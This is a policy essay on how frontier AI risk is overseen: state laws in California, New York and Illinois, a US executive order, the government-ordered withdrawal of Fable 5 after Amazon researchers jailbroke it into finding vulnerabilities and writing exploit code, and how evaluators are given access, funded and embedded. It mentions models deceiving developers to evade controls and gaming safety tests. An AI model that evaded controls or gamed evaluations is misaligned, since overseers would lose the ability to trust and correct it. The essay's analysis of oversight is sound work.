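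SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the attorney general challenged Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research by "less than a factor of 2", the state could point to the private estimate of just below two. Anthropic could answer that its statement matched its best guess, and it would probably win. The ban works better against a company that hides a bad test result than against one that describes an uncertain estimate as reassuringly as it honestly can.

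If a developer redacts a document that the law requires, it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. In a dispute, the state could then compare what the company knew with what it published.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum. A company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework. SB 53 requires the company to justify any material change within 30 days, but does not require the justification to be good.

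### Which incidents count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which the EU's complaints tool does not allow. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Because the channel only covers incidents, a researcher who thinks a company has wrongly cleared a model cannot use it until an incident occurs.

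The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories apply only when death, injury or catastrophic damage has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably would not qualify, because there were no reports of deaths or of damage near $1 billion. It might still fall under the fourth category, but OpenAI could argue that exploiting a security flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer. A law meant to give governments early warning may therefore not cover one of the clearest warnings so far. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

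The public will learn little about individual incidents, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual summary, due in January 2027, will give only combined, anonymised figures.

No enforcement case under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public ruling. In February the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating xAI, but over sexual images generated without people's consent. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that without mandatory third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". It is too early to say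 whether that prediction is right, but the state has few ways to discover an undisclosed breach.

### New York and the first mandatory audits

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version that the legislature passed in 2025 because it required companies' safety protocols to be reasonable, not just published. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this version as closer to California's law, but with marked differences.

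New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California normally allows, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, enforce some of the act itself. This office may be the most important difference, because its staff and rule-making power could let it press developers on a vague framework, whereas a prosecutor has to wait for a violation. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, but the insurance publisher IRMI notes that they have no right to sue under the act.

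| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Annual independent audit | No, though an earlier draft had one | No, though an earlier draft had one | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes significantly further than the other two state laws because large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California had considered requiring audits from 2030, to give what a California Assembly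 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. A later California Legislature analysis records that amendments removed the requirement.

Auditors under the Illinois law will check whether companies comply "with their own standards", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could discover, for example, that Google DeepMind released a model without the approval its framework requires, but would first have to find out who was supposed to give it. If the right people wrongly concluded from the evidence that a model was below a threshold, the company would still have followed its procedure, and the auditor would probably have no violation to report. Anthropic already commissions a yearly procedural review, so the law's main effect on the company may be to require it to continue.

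The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defended California's approach in November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its network of evaluators, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

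This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. Companies write the summaries that the state receives, and SB 53 does not require anyone independent to check them. Few people know enough to do so. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives the incident reports.

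### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gives a threshold decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording seems to cover both the level of the threshold and the decision about each model.

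The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA cannot appeal under it. The lack of an appeal would matter little if the scheme were truly voluntary, since a developer could release its model anyway.

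One commentary in Just Security called the tests a "sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models but said it was unfortunate that the results would not be binding. A second Just Security commentary argued that the president could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory without a statute. Ten days after the president signed the order, the administration used another method to stop a release.

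### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

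The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. At that point the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The evidence turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

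Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names for the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If these results are right, Amazon had found a gap in the safeguards but no danger specific to Fable 5. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the government has not published any evidence against it.

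The government had some reason for caution. Fable 5 had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and someone had got past those safeguards, if only slightly, within days of release. A rule-out standard might justify suspending access until testers knew how much more the jailbreak could unlock. But the order did not fit that worry very well, because it left American criminals free to use the model and included Mythos 5, whose safeguards were not the subject of Amazon's report. Its terms make more sense if the concern was that foreign governments would get the capability, in which case the jailbreak was less of a reason for the order. Outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

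It is also unclear what standard the government applied. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so treating a narrow one as grounds for withdrawal "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

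### What Anthropic could have contested

Anthropic disputed the evidence directly with officials. Its legal arguments were also fairly strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from all countries. It also did not explain in the letter what military intelligence use the models would serve.

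The larger question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

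Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, and the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as a release of technology.

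A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. Its choice is understandable, since a lawsuit could have taken much longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable, and Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill for its next release. But a right to challenge a decision is worth much less if the developer can't risk the delay or the loss of goodwill.

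### What changed before the models came back

On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

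Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its testing would have been more useful before June 12 than after. But CAISI did not make the decision, and under the executive order its parent agency is only one of several bodies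 that the lead departments must consult.

The government explained the return almost as briefly as it had explained the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching someone who should not have them. Lutnick did not explain how a filter on one technique had reduced that risk. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes another post, in which he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Licensing systems grant approval, but the June 2 order had stated that it did not create such a system.

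Because no standard existed, Anthropic proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. A score like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. The standard is still an industry proposal, and Anthropic, its main sponsor, had just lost access to its own product.

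### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who can read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain directly because the UK AI Security Institute relies on early access to test American models.

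Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. His best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had a legal right to refuse, but it had seen the government issue an order against its competitor Anthropic two weeks earlier. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

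The order does not explain why the tests are classified, but there are good reasons to keep at least some of them secret. A serious test of hacking ability might use unfixed security flaws, and publishing it would help attackers. The level of ability that concerns the NSA could also reveal something about what American defences can withstand. Secrecy also makes the tests more accurate, because the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. OpenAI had this concern about the public test it gave Astra.

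These reasons apply much less to the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish which developers should submit models, how long a review takes, what happens if a model is over the threshold, and how a developer can object. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". But one comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at the AI companies lack security clearances, and calls it "egregious" to classify how the scheme works.

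Without a published standard, outside researchers cannot check whether the tests measure real danger, and nobody can check whether the government treats companies alike. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had a limited launch for 12. Fable 5 may have been more dangerous, or officials may have learned from that case and intervened earlier with GPT-5.6. The administration had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but the secrecy prevents the government from showing that it was legitimate.

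Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the night it disabled its models, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

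## What companies do with outside findings

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 began when Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a filter against their technique and described it publicly. Anthropic had a strong reason to act, since the government was keeping the model off the market. Companies rarely face that kind of pressure, and it is usually much harder to tell what they do with the problems outsiders find.

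### Few findings get a public response

Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

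They classed 211 of these findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' public safety frameworks. The last condition is well chosen because companies can't easily dismiss a kind of hazard that their own industry's policies describe.

The team also set criteria in advance for significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For each, it looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The team found no qualifying response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

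This doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps to avoid showing attackers where to look. It might announce the fix without mentioning who found the problem, or it might have already known about the problem. Even a company that published a convincing rebuttal would count as not having responded, because a rebuttal is not a mitigation. The data also leave out problems that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed without anyone publishing anything.

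If companies quietly fixed the problem in half of the 154 cases, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. If they fixed none, they acted on 14%. The public record is consistent with both. The data could also make companies look more responsive than they are, because any report a developer blocked an evaluator from publishing is missing. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways others can attribute and verify.

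OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide how much weight to give outside evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed. This is still a serious problem when a company doesn't explain what it did with a finding, because outsiders can't tell whether it had good reasons to reject the finding or overlooked it.

Governments also did little with the findings. The team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. This is less damning than the figure for companies, because one test of one model can easily justify changing the model but rarely justifies changing the law.

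The study also compares evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms like those in other industries, covering everything from access to follow-up, could make companies respond more consistently. Even a rule that only required companies to reply to every serious finding by a fixed date would help outsiders distinguish a quiet fix from neglect, though companies could still reject findings.

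### Who does the testing and who pays for it

Companies produce much of the evidence they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The count doesn't show how much each evaluation mattered, and one thorough outside study can provide more evidence than a dozen quick internal tests.

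The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers. An evaluator that has seen several companies' models can compare them, but if its method misses a dangerous capability at one company, it will probably miss the same capability at the others.

Some of the evaluators' money comes from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that fund multiple evaluators. Funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance. An evaluator with only a few possible funders will be reluctant to upset any of them, even if none of them makes a threat. The funding map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network could be more or less concentrated.

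Evaluators that turn down developers' money can still have their independence questioned. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters have long worried about AI. Critics can therefore disagree about whether an evaluator is too close to the companies or too hostile to them.

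### What an evaluator can establish with limited access

An outside evaluator who tests a model already on sale is testing the model and its safeguards together. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but very little about what the model could do without them. If it helps, the evaluator learns that the model has the ability and that the safeguards failed.

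An evaluator with little access can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability, but can almost never show that it lacks one. Under a rule-out standard, the company must show that the model lacks the capability, so a clean result from a shallow outside test adds little to its case, even if it looks reassuring in a system card.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

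| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

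Charnock and colleagues believe these levels correspond to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes as appropriate. Before an evaluation starts, developers and regulators could use the levels to specify what the evaluator will get.

Under this scheme, evaluators should have AL3 access when their results will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold that controls its release. In practice, they often get only black-box access. A company can make black-box access much more useful by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and turning off the filters around it. But white-box access also lets evaluators retrain the model to draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

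For anyone to repeat a test, evaluators need continued access to the same version of the model. If a company keeps training a model after an outsider tests it, the results describe a slightly different model from the one the company releases. The difference might be trivial, but the evaluator can't know that without testing the final version.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model fails a task, the evaluator has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test is broken. An evaluator with only a few days may not have time to do this, and would then take a broken test as evidence that the model is safe. Extra time can also help the company,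 because an evaluator who can rerun a test is less likely to report a danger that isn't there.

Some thresholds also depend on facts that no test of a model can reveal, such as how fast a company's research is progressing or how heavily it relies on its own models. An evaluator needs the company's internal records to assess these thresholds.

Companies have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry technical know-how from one to another, and someone with grey-box access can sometimes work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where reviewers read documents on site. They concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for large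 models.

### Who gets to see the results

Even an evaluator with full access needs permission to share what it learns. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR was able to state that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

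METR could not give the same assurance about its November study of Anthropic. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the study. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, for the reasons it had already given for the redactions.

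White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", called it a trade-off, and wrote that Anthropic was still assessing it. The company's reasons are much weaker as objections to showing the report to a few legislators in confidence. Committees do leak, but a company can reduce that risk, for example by letting members read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy.

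White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That agreement doesn't help anyone check the conclusions, because METR and Anthropic drew on the same evidence and only they had seen all of it.

### The model that Britain did not test

A company can also decline outside testing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 9, 2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Semafor gave no reason, but reported fears in Britain that reviewing frontier AI would be left to Washington alone.

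One possible explanation is that the secret US testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, though the public does not know whether it does. Anthropic might also have been short of time or thought that American testing was enough. It would reflect much worse on Anthropic if the company made the decision by preference than if the US government made it through a legal restriction.

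On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. So Anthropic was willing to accept outside scrutiny, but it chose who would provide it. A company that can choose its evaluators can avoid the one most likely to find a particular problem, even if they are all honest.

The Seoul commitments did not clearly forbid this, because they require a company to consider outside results only "as appropriate". The refusal doesn't seem to have ended the relationship. In the December letter, White wrote that Anthropic valued its work with the institute on the safety and security of its models and looked forward to continuing it.

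### Evaluators inside the company

Also in September, the heads of several companies endorsed much deeper access. Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. In a passage quoted by SE Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he wrote that the evaluators would verify that a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

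An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum cites similar calls by Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees. This would remove several of the limits on ordinary outside tests, because an evaluator who is present for months can test the final version, find out why a test failed, and learn whether the company's own staff disagreed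 about a threshold.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture, although Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but if it invests $1 billion in a new line of business, it has a reason to keep its first major customer there happy.

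Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

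METR's six-member team could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR published its heavily redacted November study under these terms.

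### What evaluators asked for

More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Stephen Casper of the Belfer study, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, and so have an interest in companies taking on more evaluators, though all signed in a personal capacity.

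The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter, and can publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and has limited time to do so.
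- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach some.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's arrangements meet some of these conditions better than others. It has brought in several organisations. Paying Accenture doesn't break the first condition unless the payment depends on the results. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and it would fail the condition if a significant part of that work involves business with Anthropic.

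The letter's access condition asks that evaluators see what the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments can see. Anthropic promises only access comparable to an employee's, and since July 2026 it has no longer promised its full risk report to all staff with regular clearance. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might therefore not see the document in which the company explains its conclusions about thresholds.

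The letter's publication condition would help less than its signatories might hope. Anthropic could defend its redactions of METR's study as protecting intellectual property, and perhaps public safety. The letter allows redactions for both reasons and doesn't specify who would decide whether one went too far.

### Doubts about embedding

Embedded evaluators still depend on the company they are evaluating. In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. SE Gyges had already argued that it would not, saying that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

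Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for mandatory external reviews also exclude people with close personal ties to its staff.

METR's ties to Anthropic are a fair concern, but its later work is evidence against capture. In November METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, though the company's public report suggested it had not. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left that out. Gyges goes too far in writing that the plan "looks like an attempt to evade oversight", but the point about authority stands. Bank supervisors are there by law, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes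 their conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on tests of its behaviour may just have learned to game them.

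If she is right, an embedded evaluator will often give a second opinion rather than check a fact. That is still useful, since two groups with different incentives are less likely to make the same mistake. But if the evidence stays secret, readers have to decide whose judgment to trust, and the field learns little about how to improve the next assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a similar worry in its title. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also thought expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access.

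### How much power evaluators have

None of these company arrangements gives an evaluator a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and companies have been fairly open about this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of internal teams, who assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. In the Accenture announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", and under its policy the same two executives still decide.

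The signatories of the open letter asked for direct contact with the board at most, not a vote. How much that contact would help depends on the board's powers. An evaluator who persuaded OpenAI's board could change the outcome, because that board can overrule the company's leadership. Anthropic's board has no formal say in a finding that a model falls short of a threshold. An evaluator could also go to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, if it counts as one of the letter's "privileged oversight bodies". The trust could respond only by requesting a review or using its power over board seats.

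An outside expert has more influence when working for a regulator. If the European Commission appoints experts to test a model, their findings go to an institution that can fine the developer or order changes. The experts still don't decide anything, but the developer can't end their work because it dislikes the results. The external tests that the EU's Code of Practice requires don't give experts this influence on their own, because the developer still decides.

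An evaluator's main source of power is the ability to publish its findings. A company has good reason to be careful about declaring a model below a threshold if it knows an informed outsider will publicly disagree. This pressure is strongest if the evaluator can publish before the company releases the model, while customers, regulators and the company's own staff can still object.

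## Whether an independent body should decide

The alternative to a company deciding for itself is an adjudicator, a body whose decision binds the company. One can argue for an adjudicator without accusing anyone at the company of dishonesty, because people who bear only part of the harm from a mistake tend to guard against it too little.

### What each decider stands to lose

Suppose that a needless declaration, about a model that has not crossed the threshold, costs C. This includes delayed sales and the price of extra safeguards. A missed crossing costs H, the harm from leaving a dangerous model without them. If the probability that the model has crossed is p, declaring costs (1 − p) × C on average and staying silent costs p × H. Declaring is therefore the cheaper choice when

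p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H).

If C is 1 and H is 99, the cut-off is 1%. A developer that bears all of C but only a tenth of H, because most of the victims would be strangers, would have a cut-off of 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9.2%. A regulator might bear all of H, in blame, but only a tenth of C, because it has no models to sell. Its cut-off would be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 99), or about 0.1%.

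Neither the developer nor the regulator decides as society would want. If the probability of a crossing is 5%, the developer stays silent, and society's expected loss is 4.95, compared with 0.95 if the developer had declared a crossing. If the probability is 0.5%, the regulator declares one, and the expected loss is about 1, compared with about 0.5 for staying silent. The regulator's mistake is much smaller, since it adds about 0.5 to the expected loss while the developer's adds 4.

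That result depends on precautions being cheap. If the response is a halt that costs as much as the harm, so that C and H are both 99, society's cut-off is 50%. The developer's cut-off is 91% and the regulator's is 9%, so each is 41 percentage points from society's. On this reasoning, the case for an outside decider is stronger for filters and security measures than for halts.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured C or H for a frontier model. The formula also leaves out, among other things, the costs of a correct declaration and the chance that the response fails to prevent the harm. Developers care about their reputations, and they and their families would be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe. A government that wants its own AI industry to win might bear much more than a tenth of C.

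The most important omission is unequal information. A developer that knew for certain whether its model had crossed the threshold would always declare correctly, however little of H it bore. A regulator that knew only that 5% of such models cross would declare that all of them had crossed and be wrong 95% of the time. An independent body without good access could easily do worse than a biased developer. But a developer that bears little of H also has less reason to run the tests that would show whether its model has crossed.

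Experts were already worried about incentives in autumn 2024, when *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 of them for a white paper by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. Leaving the task to governments alone averaged −0.42, while giving it to panels of governments, companies, academics and others averaged 1.08.

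The experts surveyed gave accredited third parties the most support for verifying whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.28), followed by state actors (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Support for third parties fell to 0.46 when the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors. The experts therefore mostly wanted qualified outsiders involved, without excluding the companies. The survey did not cover whose verdict should bind the developer, though participants wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). Schuett and colleagues also warn that a survey about thresholds may have led participants to see thresholds as a good idea.

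### Who would decide under each proposal

The mildest proposal is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed such reviews in 2025, and Anthropic's yearly procedural review and the Illinois audits are similar. None of these would correct a wrong conclusion if the company had followed its procedure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a deeper check. Auditors would review governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, interview staff, and compare the company's practices with its own policy, regulations and industry best practice. They would grade their confidence on four levels. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach it. The top two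 are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. An adjudicator would face the same limit.

The company could correct factual errors in an audit, and findings would expire when the assumptions behind them were no longer true. An auditor's opinion would not bind the company unless a regulator or contract made it binding.

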